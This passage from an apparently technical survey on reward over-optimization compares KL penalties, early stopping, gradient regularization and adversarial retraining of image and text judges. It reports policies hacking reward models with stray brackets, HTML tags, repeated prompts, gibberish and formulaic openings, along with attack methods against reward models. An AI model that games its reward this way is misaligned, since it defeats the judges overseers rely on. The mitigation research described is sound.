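A value now stays large only if it improves the match with the prompt enough to offset the penalty. The rest shrink towards zero, which removes some of the stray texture. The team lets the penalty decay by 0.005 over a run and reports more coherent, better-structured pictures, though it did not measure the effect separately.

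Minimizing this loss favours latents that score well and are also probable under a normal distribution centred on zero, because the logarithm of that distribution's density falls with the square of the distance from zero. VQGAN's real latents may not follow that distribution, so the penalty is only a rough substitute for staying close to what the generator produces.

### Building an image from coarse and fine layers

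Direct Ascent Synthesis, Fort and Whitaker's method from 2025, uses no generator at all. It writes the image as a sum of layers:

$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here each layer P_r is an image of r by r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The method enlarges every layer to full size, adds them up, and applies the tanh function to squeeze the sum into the valid brightness range. The optimizer adjusts all the layers at once to raise the CLIP score.

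The layers change which images the optimizer reaches first, but they don't rule any out, since the largest layer could produce static by itself. The 1 by 1 layer holds a single colour that affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. If making every pixel slightly bluer would raise the score, the pixels' gradients add up and this layer changes a lot. If a fine pattern of brighter and darker pixels would raise it, the gradients cancel and only the finest layers change much. Broad shapes therefore form quickly and fine adversarial textures slowly. This is probably much of the explanation, although Fort and Whitaker say a complete theory is still missing.

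A run takes 100 steps of gradient descent. At each step, the method scores 32 copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and overlaid with random noise. It works on a larger 336 by 336 pixel canvas and keeps the middle, so shifting never exposes a blank edge. Three CLIP models supply the gradient, though one is enough.

Fort and Whitaker use three pictures to show what each part of their method contributes. Plain pixel optimization gave noise. Adding altered copies and several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent picture. Adding the layers produced a natural-looking image, though the layers also need the shifts and the noise to work.

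In natural images, the power at spatial frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², so detail that is twice as fine has a quarter of the power. The method's images follow the same rule, whereas white noise has equal power at every frequency. This shows that the images have a natural balance of coarse and fine detail, but not that they depict the right thing, because meaningless noise can also have a 1/f² spectrum.

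Writing passes this filter easily. Letters consist of broad strokes, and many photographs contain them, so the search tended to spell out what the prompt asked for. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker subtract the image's score for the text "Optical Character Recognition":

$$\cos\big(f(I), u_{\text{prompt}}\big) - 0.3\,\cos\big(f(I), u_{\text{OCR}}\big)$$

where f(I) is the image's embedding and each u is a text's embedding. For some pictures they doubled the weight to 0.6. They also subtract the score for "multiple exposure", which stops the search from stacking several images on top of one another. A preference for natural image statistics thus dealt with adversarial textures, while the typographic exploit needed its own remedy.

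Fort and Whitaker's evidence consists of sample pictures without human ratings. Quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models gave poor results for no obvious reason.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, optimized images to match how Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model, represents a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer. They then asked GPT-5, as a held-out judge, what the images showed. With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals and activities in images made from the first layer. Without the hint, it reliably recognized only animals. Many images contained the word itself, and many that GPT-5 recognized would be hard for a person to make out.

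The method mostly failed at Gemma's middle levels, where the model's representations of "apple" and "orange" were closer to white noise than to photographs of either fruit. Favouring natural images helps only if the scorer ranks those images correctly.

### What a KL penalty aims for

For language models, the usual restriction is a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. Training maximizes

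$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where b sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible policy, define a new distribution that multiplies the starting probabilities by an exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/b}$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result turns the objective into

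$$b \log Z(x) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use this result to compare two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{b}\right)$$

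Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in a million responses, and the judge scores it 10 points above ordinary answers, which all score the same. With b = 1, the exponential is about 22,000, and the exploit makes up about 2% of the optimal policy's responses. With b = 0.5, the exponential is about 485 million, and the exploit makes up more than 99%. The share reaches half at b ≈ 0.72. A modest change in the penalty can therefore turn a harmless policy into a useless one, and a developer who doesn't know the exploit can't calculate at what penalty this happens.

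The formula is more reassuring for a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. If an exploit and a correct answer both earn 1, their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the starting model. If that model solves a problem one time in eight and answers "{" once in 10,000 attempts, the trained policy would still give 1,250 correct answers for every "{". The exploit can dominate only on problems that the starting model almost never solves. But in practice the same weights serve every prompt, so a habit learned on those problems may spread to others. Huang and colleagues trained their policy, which did learn to answer "{", without a KL penalty.

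### The same target in guided diffusion

Guided diffusion aims for a distribution of the same form. If p₀ is the distribution of images that a diffusion model has learned, sampling follows the gradient of log p₀. Guidance with scale s adds s times the gradient of the judge's score:

$$\nabla_x \log p_0(x) + s\,\nabla_x r(x) = \nabla_x \log\big[\,p_0(x)\,e^{\,s\,r(x)}\,\big]$$

The target is thus proportional to p₀(x)e^{s r(x)}, which is the optimum under a KL penalty with b = 1/s. Doubling the guidance scale has the same effect on the target as halving b.

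This is only an approximation at noisy steps. The exact correction depends on the average of e^{s r} over all the clean images that the noisy image could become, but CLIP guidance in GLIDE used CLIP's score for the noisy image itself. GLIDE's raters preferred the images made without CLIP, so aiming for a distribution of this form does not guarantee good results.

### KL penalties on image generators

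Reinforcement learning on image generators uses the KL penalty too. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) includes it in the objective for flow matching models, close relatives of diffusion models that learn a velocity carrying noise towards an image. At each sampling step, the trained model and the original define normal distributions with the same variance σ², and the KL divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_0 \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

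where μ_θ and μ₀ are their means. Like VQGAN-CLIP's penalty, this is a squared distance, but from the original model's prediction instead of from zero.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without the penalty. The first was GenEval, a program that checks the number, colour and position of objects. The second was a program that checks how accurately the model renders requested text, and the third was PickScore. On separate prompts, the team measured image quality with the DeQA model and predicted human preference with ImageReward.

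| Reward in training | KL penalty | Score on the reward | Image quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

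With the two programs, the penalty preserved image quality and barely reduced the reward. With PickScore, image quality stayed good with or without the penalty, but without it different random seeds produced nearly identical pictures. The penalty preserves variety because, under the formula for π*, images with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had in the original generator.

These results look better for the KL penalty than those of Gao and colleagues, who found that it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The reward may explain the difference. The score from a program that counts objects depends only on the count, so the penalty can preserve the rest of the picture without opposing the reward.

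The penalized Flow-GRPO runs needed longer training. To measure this drawback, He and colleagues compared runs of equal length. After 2,000 steps on GenEval, they scored the images with HPSv3, a newer model of human preference, and measured how much images for the same prompt differed.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
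| KL penalty, b = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO penalizes only images whose scores look suspicious. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that scores lower on the optimized reward, then subtracts the average of that share under two other judges. A large difference suggests that the optimized reward is too high for that image. Penalizing about the most suspicious 10% of images was enough to prevent the worst damage, though HPSv3 still fell slightly below its starting value. GARDO also increases the reward for good images that differ from others in their group, which accounts for much of the gain in diversity.

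GARDO's third change is to replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. In theory, this weakens the penalty. Training to the optimum again after a reset multiplies π₀ by e^{r/b} a second time, which gives π₀e^{2r/b}, the optimum for half the original b. In the earlier example, a single reset at b = 1 would raise the exploit's relative weight from 0.02 to 485. The check for suspicious images therefore has to make up for the lost protection, and it fails if the other judges overrate the same images.

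Staying close to the starting model can also prevent useful learning. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models trained to draw one to nine objects were asked to draw ten. The starting model succeeded 1% of the time. The success rate rose to 9% after training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model (b = 0.04), 28% after training without the penalty, and 38% after training with GARDO.

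PPO and GRPO also limit how far a single update can move the policy. According to *GRPO-Guard*, this limit works poorly in flow matching models. Repairing it reduces over-optimization but cannot eliminate reward hacking that comes from the reward model's errors.

### When extreme scores cost almost nothing

A KL penalty penalizes making an improbable output more common, but if that output's score is large enough, the gain from a tiny increase in its probability can outweigh the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse this by writing the proxy score as the gold score V plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the probability that X exceeds t shrinks more slowly than e^{−kt} for every k > 0.

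Suppose that scores above t occur with probability 1/t³ under the starting model. Now take a policy that copies the starting model, except that once in 1,000 responses it produces an output scoring at least 10,000. This raises the average proxy score by at least about 10. If α is the new frequency of such outputs and q the old one, the cost is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{q} = 0.001 \times \log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

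A policy that produces an output scoring a million once in 100,000 responses achieves the same average gain of 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its responses are the same as before, so the gold score need not improve. If the tail shrank like e^{−t} instead, that gain would require about 10 nats however the policy achieved it. With heavy tails, the optimum π* doesn't exist, because Z, the average of e^{r/b} under the starting model, is infinite for every b.

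Kwa and colleagues also prove a more favourable result. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the gold score without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it.

To find out which case applies, the team examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the distribution of scores looked approximately normal, which is light-tailed. Its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. The best token sequence found by a gradient-guided search scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's average response, but the chat model would almost never write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02.

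Heavy tails are therefore not a good explanation for the failures of these reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts. Even with heavy tails, the theorem proves only that a bad policy with a high score exists, and training may not find it. Limiting the range of the reward rules out this kind of failure but does not prevent reward hacking in general, since policies have exploited verifiers that output only 0 or 1.

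### Stopping early and choosing n

A simpler way to stay close to the starting model is to stop optimizing sooner. Black and colleagues did this by hand, by picking the last good version of each image generator. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name early stopping and KL penalties as the two widely used remedies for diffusion models, and point out that there was little statistical evidence for either.

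Early stopping also depends on noticing the problem in time. Ba and colleagues point out that stopping early ends a run before collapse but doesn't remove the cause. In their system, a vision-language model checks the images for the first mild signs of collapse, because a run is hard to rescue later. When it finds them, the system drops the reward model responsible and resumes from an earlier checkpoint.

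In best-of-n, stopping early means choosing a smaller n. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a way to calculate the best value. Let u be a response's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and g(u) the average gold score at that percentile. The highest of n percentiles has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the expected gold score is

$$G(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n\,u^{\,n-1}\,du$$

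and the best n is where its derivative is zero. As an example, take g(u) = u − 0.5u⁹⁹. The gold score then follows the proxy up to about the 96th percentile and falls to 0.5 at the very top. The integral gives

$$G(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{0.5\,n}{n+99}$$

This rises from 0.50 for a single sample to a peak of 0.87 at n = 15, then falls to 0.74 at n = 100 and 0.54 at n = 1,000. A judge that is wrong about only the top few percent of responses can thus undo most of the benefit of a large search.

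A developer can also use soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses with probability proportional to e^{λr}. Setting λ = 0 gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Soft best-of-n approximates π*, which is impractical to sample from directly because each token's probability depends on the scores of every possible continuation.

Khalaf and colleagues tested both approaches with small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A well-chosen n or λ avoided over-optimization in the cases where it occurred, but when the proxy always conflicted with the gold score, it was best not to optimize at all. Their method needs gold scores for a sample of responses, so it can't find the right stopping point from the proxy alone.

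### Avoiding narrow peaks in the reward

Distance from the starting model is only an indirect sign that a judge has become unreliable. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use steepness instead. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, the judge is probably wrong about at least one, because real quality rarely changes so abruptly. They therefore let the policy move freely but penalize steep changes in its average reward J as its weights θ vary:

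$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

The method estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient twice, at the current weights and again after a small step along the gradient. In one set-up, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

The team trained Qwen2.5 models on school arithmetic problems. In some runs a program checked the answers, and in others Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored them from 1 to 5 against the reference. The table shows how many test problems the policies solved.

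| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the smaller policy learned to exploit the LLM judge by adding excessive brackets and new HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on the test problems fell, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. The penalty kept the larger policy from failing almost completely but lowered the smaller one's accuracy when a program gave the reward. Restricting the search apparently does more good than harm only when the judge is easy to exploit.

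The gradient penalty also did better than the KL penalty on general instructions. It raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference answers from 26.3% to 59.2%, while the KL penalty raised it to 52.8%. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers, so this result would not reveal errors in its preferences.

Reference resets also helped, even though they should only weaken the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, they raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no value of b without resets did as well. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to training settling into flatter regions between resets, where they found the reward model more accurate.

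Their theory assumes that similar answers have similar quality, which isn't always true of text, where one wrong digit can spoil a solution. The penalty also does nothing about broad errors. For example, a judge that slightly overrates every formatted answer may not create a steep peak.

### What text has in place of natural image statistics

Keeping the search close to familiar outputs works for both images and text, and both can use the same KL penalty. The layers of Direct Ascent Synthesis have no exact equivalent in text. They use simple arithmetic, with no trained generator, to favour natural-looking images. This works because photographs share strong regularities that adversarial textures break. Text also has regularities, such as how often common words appear, but a false or empty answer can follow them as well as a true one. In practice, the only strong substitute is a language model,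 and its distribution already contains many of the outputs that judges overrate.

A KL penalty is therefore most effective against long gibberish, which the starting model would almost never write, and much weaker against traits the judge favours. If 8% of the starting model's answers are lists, a score advantage of 2.4b is enough to make lists half of the optimal policy's answers. The penalty is weaker still against convincing mistakes. If the starting model writes a plausible wrong proof 30% of the time and a correct one 3% of the time, and the judge accepts both, then at any penalty strength the optimal policy still writes ten wrong proofs for every correct one.

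## Training the judge to resist its optimizer

Keeping a policy close to its starting model limits the damage a judge's errors can do, but the errors remain. A developer can also retrain the judge to remove them. One way is to train it on the kinds of output it will score during optimization. Another is adversarial training, which searches for outputs the judge scores wrongly and trains it on those. Both need correct labels for the new outputs, and such labels are much easier to get for images than for text.

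### Training CLIP on noisy images

A scorer that guides a diffusion model has to score noisy, blurry images for much of the process, but the public CLIP was trained on ordinary web images. Nichol and colleagues suspected that this was why people who guided diffusion models with it needed altered copies of each image and extra loss terms to get recognizable pictures. For GLIDE, they therefore trained CLIP models on captioned images with noise added on the diffusion model's schedule. The image encoder received the noisy image and the noise level, and the training objective stayed the same. They needed no new labels, because a photograph can keep its caption after noise is added.

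They compared one of these noise-aware CLIP models with a popular program that guided diffusion using the public CLIP and the extra tricks. The noise-aware model was trained on the same images and captions as the public CLIP, and they judged its pictures to be as good or better without any tricks. The evidence is a set of sample pictures, and the two set-ups also used different diffusion models.

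Noise-aware training did not make CLIP safe to optimize against, since GLIDE's raters still preferred images made without CLIP guidance. The training images were real ones with random noise added, and none had been optimized for a high score, so they probably did little to prepare CLIP for an optimizer.

### Refreshing a reward model during training

The counterpart in language is to keep training the reward model on the current policy's answers. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, using a reward model that receives the reference answer. A rule-based program provides the training labels. In a test, 96% of the answers the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. Cooper therefore uses the program mainly to identify correct answers.

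After each GRPO update, Cooper picks one of the current policy's answers that the program accepts. A small language model rewrites it to end in a wrong result, and the program checks that the result is wrong. Cooper then trains the reward model to score the original above the rewritten version. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
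|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Refreshed reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 and the policy's accuracy collapsed, whereas the reward stayed near 0.5 with the refreshed model. The refreshed model's accuracy on a fixed set of graded answers hardly changed from 89.7%, so this test did not detect the protection that the updates gave it. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, by contrast, had become both more accurate and easier to exploit.

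It is unclear why refreshing works so well. The wrong answers in the new pairs came from the rewriting model, so the reward model was never directly trained to reject the policy's exploits. Perhaps a judge that keeps changing gives the policy too little time to settle on one exploit. The practical benefit is small, because the refreshed model beat the program by only half a point and refreshing it required the program.

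### Retraining on known exploits

Open-ended tasks have no such program. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for counselling conversations. Their reward model was trained on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. Over 200 steps, the reward kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By the end of training, about 60% of the policy's replies began with "Okay".

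The team had listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each with a high-scoring reply that showed none of the habits and a rejected reply that showed at least one, and retrained the reward model on the old and new data together. Its accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against it, the policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had mostly developed new habits, much as Lyu and colleagues' policies switched to another exploit when a rule blocked one.

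Baldo and colleagues had better results with Dynalize, which leaves the reward model alone and updates a list of penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's answers along with their scores, and describes at most one new habit that the reward model appears to reward. A smaller model checks every answer for the habits on the list. The reward becomes

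$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y)$$

where h_j is 1 if the answer shows habit j and 0 otherwise. With these penalties, MindEval peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, and the reward model's own score was only slightly lower than without them (0.92 against 1.00). The model that proposed the penalties also graded MindEval, but a different grader, Kimi-K3, found a similar gap at the end of training. The method also helped with creative writing, where the unpenalized policy had put the word "galactic" in almost every story.

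Dynalize works much like ArtifactReward for images, except that its list of flaws changes with the policy. It can penalize a behavior only after the policy has developed it, and only if the model that writes the penalties identifies that behavior as a flaw. Wang and colleagues warn that updating a judge alongside its policy can fail if the two converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

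### Why robust image models have meaningful gradients

Adversarial training looks for a judge's errors before a policy does. For a model f with weights θ, it solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \;\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here Δ is the set of allowed changes, such as those too faint to see, and L is the loss for an image x with label y. The inner step finds the change that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite that change.

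Models trained this way have gradients that look meaningful to people. The gradient of an ordinary classifier for "cat" looks like static, while a robust classifier's gradient shows shapes and textures of a cat. The simple scorer that multiplies pixels by weights helps explain this. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let μ_i be the average of y times pixel i, which measures how strongly that pixel goes with the label. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the average margin in the worst case is

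$$\sum_i \big(w_i\,\mu_i - \varepsilon\,|w_i|\big)$$

A weight now improves the margin only if |μ_i| is larger than ε. An ordinary scorer can add up thousands of faint correlations, each smaller than ε, but in adversarial training, putting weight on any of them lowers the margin. The remaining weights respond to differences too large for the attacker to erase, which people can usually see. This scorer's gradient is its weights, so the gradient shows those differences.

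Deep networks are more complicated, but adversarial training similarly discourages them from relying on what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. Following their gradients should therefore draw visible content in an image.

### Images from a robust CLIP

Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, applied this idea to CLIP. At each training step, they searched for a small change that made an image match its caption less well, then trained the image encoder to match the two anyway. The changes averaged about one brightness level out of 255 per pixel. They kept the changes much smaller than is usual in robustness research because they feared that larger ones would make CLIP forget what it knew. They left the text encoder unchanged.

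They tested the new scorer in CLIPDraw, a program that makes drawings by adjusting curves to raise the CLIP score. For 100 prompts, they checked whether two other CLIP models could match each drawing to its prompt.

| Scorer | Altered copies | First model picks the prompt | Second model picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 2% | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 19% | 32% |
| CLIP | Yes | 31% | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 52% | 72% |

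Without altered copies, robust training turned almost complete failure into partial success. Using altered copies with ordinary CLIP was simpler and did better than using robust CLIP without them, though combining robust training with altered copies worked best.

CLIPAG could also make pictures without a generator, by changing pixels directly. It starts from a rough low-resolution image, scores altered copies, and follows the gradient. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. For 30,000 captions, CLIPAG's pictures had an FID of 42.3, worse than DALL-E's 27.5 and GLIDE's 12.2. But the whole system has only about 150 million parameters, compared with 12 billion for DALL-E.

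Ganz and Elad later wrote in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) that their own method, CLIPAG, often produced unrealistic images and depended heavily on altered copies. With a larger CLIP model, CLIPAG's FID was 47.6 with the copies and 82.0 without them.

Their new method, CLIP-JEM, keeps the adversarial training and adds a second kind of training example. To make one, it starts from random pixels and follows the current scorer's gradient for a caption, as an image maker would. It then trains the scorer to rate the result below the real photograph for that caption. Without any altered copies, the FID fell to 26.7.

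An ordinary CLIP model still rated CLIPAG's images a closer match to their captions than CLIP-JEM's (an average of 33.4 against 31.7, where 100 is perfect). Ganz and Elad attribute this to the altered copies, which they think favour images that match the text closely but look unrealistic.

CLIP-JEM also resisted attack better than ordinary CLIP. Changing each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels raised ordinary CLIP's average score for pure noise from 0.203 to 0.304, as high as its score for a good image editor's outputs. CLIP-JEM's score for noise rose only from 0.091 to 0.096, less than half its score for the editor's outputs.

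### Training a policy to attack reward models

Adversarial training of a text judge needs another kind of search, because tokens can't change by small amounts. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a policy learns to produce the attacks. This method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and another model R₂, and rewards the attacking policy with

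$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt, and C is a constant that makes the second case always worse than the first. Training therefore pushes the policy toward answers that the target scores above T(x) and the other model scores as low as possible.

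Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models, looking for worse answers that received higher scores. Human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100% of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, and in 83% and 79% for Nvidia models with 70 and 340 billion parameters. The models had different weaknesses: the Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nvidia model did not work on the other, which fits the view that such weaknesses are often specific to a single judge.

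To repair a reward model, the team paired each successful attack with a good ordinary answer, marked the ordinary answer as preferred, and trained a new reward model on the original data plus about 1,000 of these pairs. This required no human labels. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Adding more than 1,000 or so pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

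They then trained ordinary policies against the repaired models. On real preference data, the policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with standard reward models. In a synthetic test with a known gold score, the best score improved only slightly, and most of the benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. The repaired model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 84.0%, compared with 83.3% for standard training. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

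These results are encouraging because Adv-RM's attacks look quite different from what policies usually learn. When the team trained a policy for too long, its answers were often still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Training the reward models to reject gibberish apparently also made them more reliable on ordinary answers. But Adv-RM can't find an error that both reward models share, so it offers little protection against common biases such as a preference for length.

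### Whether protection carries over between attacks

A judge that resists one attack may still fail under another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this for reward models and for two kinds of search model that score how relevant a passage is to a query. They used two families of attack. The first edits an existing text step by step:

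- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the judge's gradient to choose replacement tokens.
- Plausible swaps use a language model to suggest words that fit the context.

The second family inserts new content, either an unrelated sentence or, for search models, the query itself. An editing attack on a reward model succeeded if a rejected answer then outscored the preferred one. The search ran for up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates. An inserted sentence succeeded if it raised a good answer's score by any amount.

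The team also trained judges against most of these attacks. For edits and inserted sentences, they penalized the judge whenever an altered text ỹ outscored the original y:

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Another method made small changes to the model's token embeddings, which is the closest equivalent to adversarial training on images. The team also tried paraphrase training, as in reWordBench. The combined method used all the methods except paraphrase training. The table shows how often attacks on a 3-billion-parameter reward model succeeded, and how often the model chose the preferred answer on ordinary benchmarks.

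| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Embedding changes | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
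| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training against one kind of edit gave some protection against other edits but little against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that attack and, in reward models, also made editing attacks somewhat harder. In one search model, however, training against either type of attack made the other more successful. Training on inserted sentences raised the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%, and training on simple edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. Paraphrase training had little effect on reward models and tended to make editing attacks easier in the same search model.

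The combined method was the most robust overall, but plausible swaps still nearly always succeeded against it eventually, after an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues point out that a shorter search would have made the trained judges look much safer than they are. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Among three Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion one was generally the most robust, and inserted sentences worked better on larger models.

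The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against ordinary and combined reward models, with KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. Gemini 3 Flash compared the resulting policies' answers, with each pair presented in both orders. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the policy named first. "Medium" and "high" refer to the strength of adversarial training.

| Comparison, by reward model | KL penalty 0.01 | KL penalty 0.02 |
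|---|---|---|
| Combined (medium) vs ordinary | 46.3 / 11.1 / 42.6 | 46.1 / 14.0 / 39.9 |
| Combined (high) vs ordinary | 46.5 / 11.0 / 42.5 | 45.8 / 15.3 / 38.9 |
| Combined (medium) vs no training | 57.5 / 4.1 / 38.4 | 55.4 / 7.2 / 37.4 |
| Combined (high) vs no training | 57.7 / 5.0 / 37.3 | 55.1 / 7.8 / 37.1 |
| Ordinary vs no training | 55.5 / 5.3 / 39.2 | 52.5 / 7.3 / 40.3 |

Excluding ties, the policies trained on robust judges won 52–54% of comparisons with those trained on ordinary ones, a small but statistically significant advantage. They also tended to stay closer to the starting model. The high-strength reward model predicted preferences slightly less accurately than the ordinary one but produced better policies, so robustness apparently has a benefit that accuracy tests don't measure. However, the runs covered the prompts only once and the team did not track quality during training,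 so the results don't show whether robust judges delay a collapse.

### A cheaper repair and its limits

A developer can also weaken a known bias without retraining the whole judge. Many reward models compute their score as w·h, where h is the model's internal summary of the answer and w is a list of weights. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collected pairs in which a reward model preferred a flawed answer to a good one, and averaged the difference in h for each type of flaw. They then removed from w the part that responds to these directions:

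$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

P projects onto the directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. For each of eight reward models, the team targeted the three or four types of flaw that the model handled worst, most of them in legal answers. On average, the edit raised the share of these pairs in which the good answer scored higher from 62% to 86%. Fine-tuning on the same examples reached 70% at best. On the other types of flaw, the change ranged from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of 2. Liu and colleagues trained no policy against the edited models, and Baldo and colleagues' experience suggests that such training would push a policy toward whatever weaknesses the edit left.

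### How far the image recipe carries over

CLIP-JEM, for images, and Adv-RM, for text, both optimize against the current judge and train it to score the results lower, which makes the judge a better target for optimization. Complete protection is harder to achieve in text. For images, a limit on brightness changes covers every faint texture, including ones nobody has thought of. Text has no comparable limit, so developers have to list attacks, and the judge can stay vulnerable to any they leave out. Training on changes to embeddings avoids the need for a list, but it protected reward models less than most training on actual text edits did.

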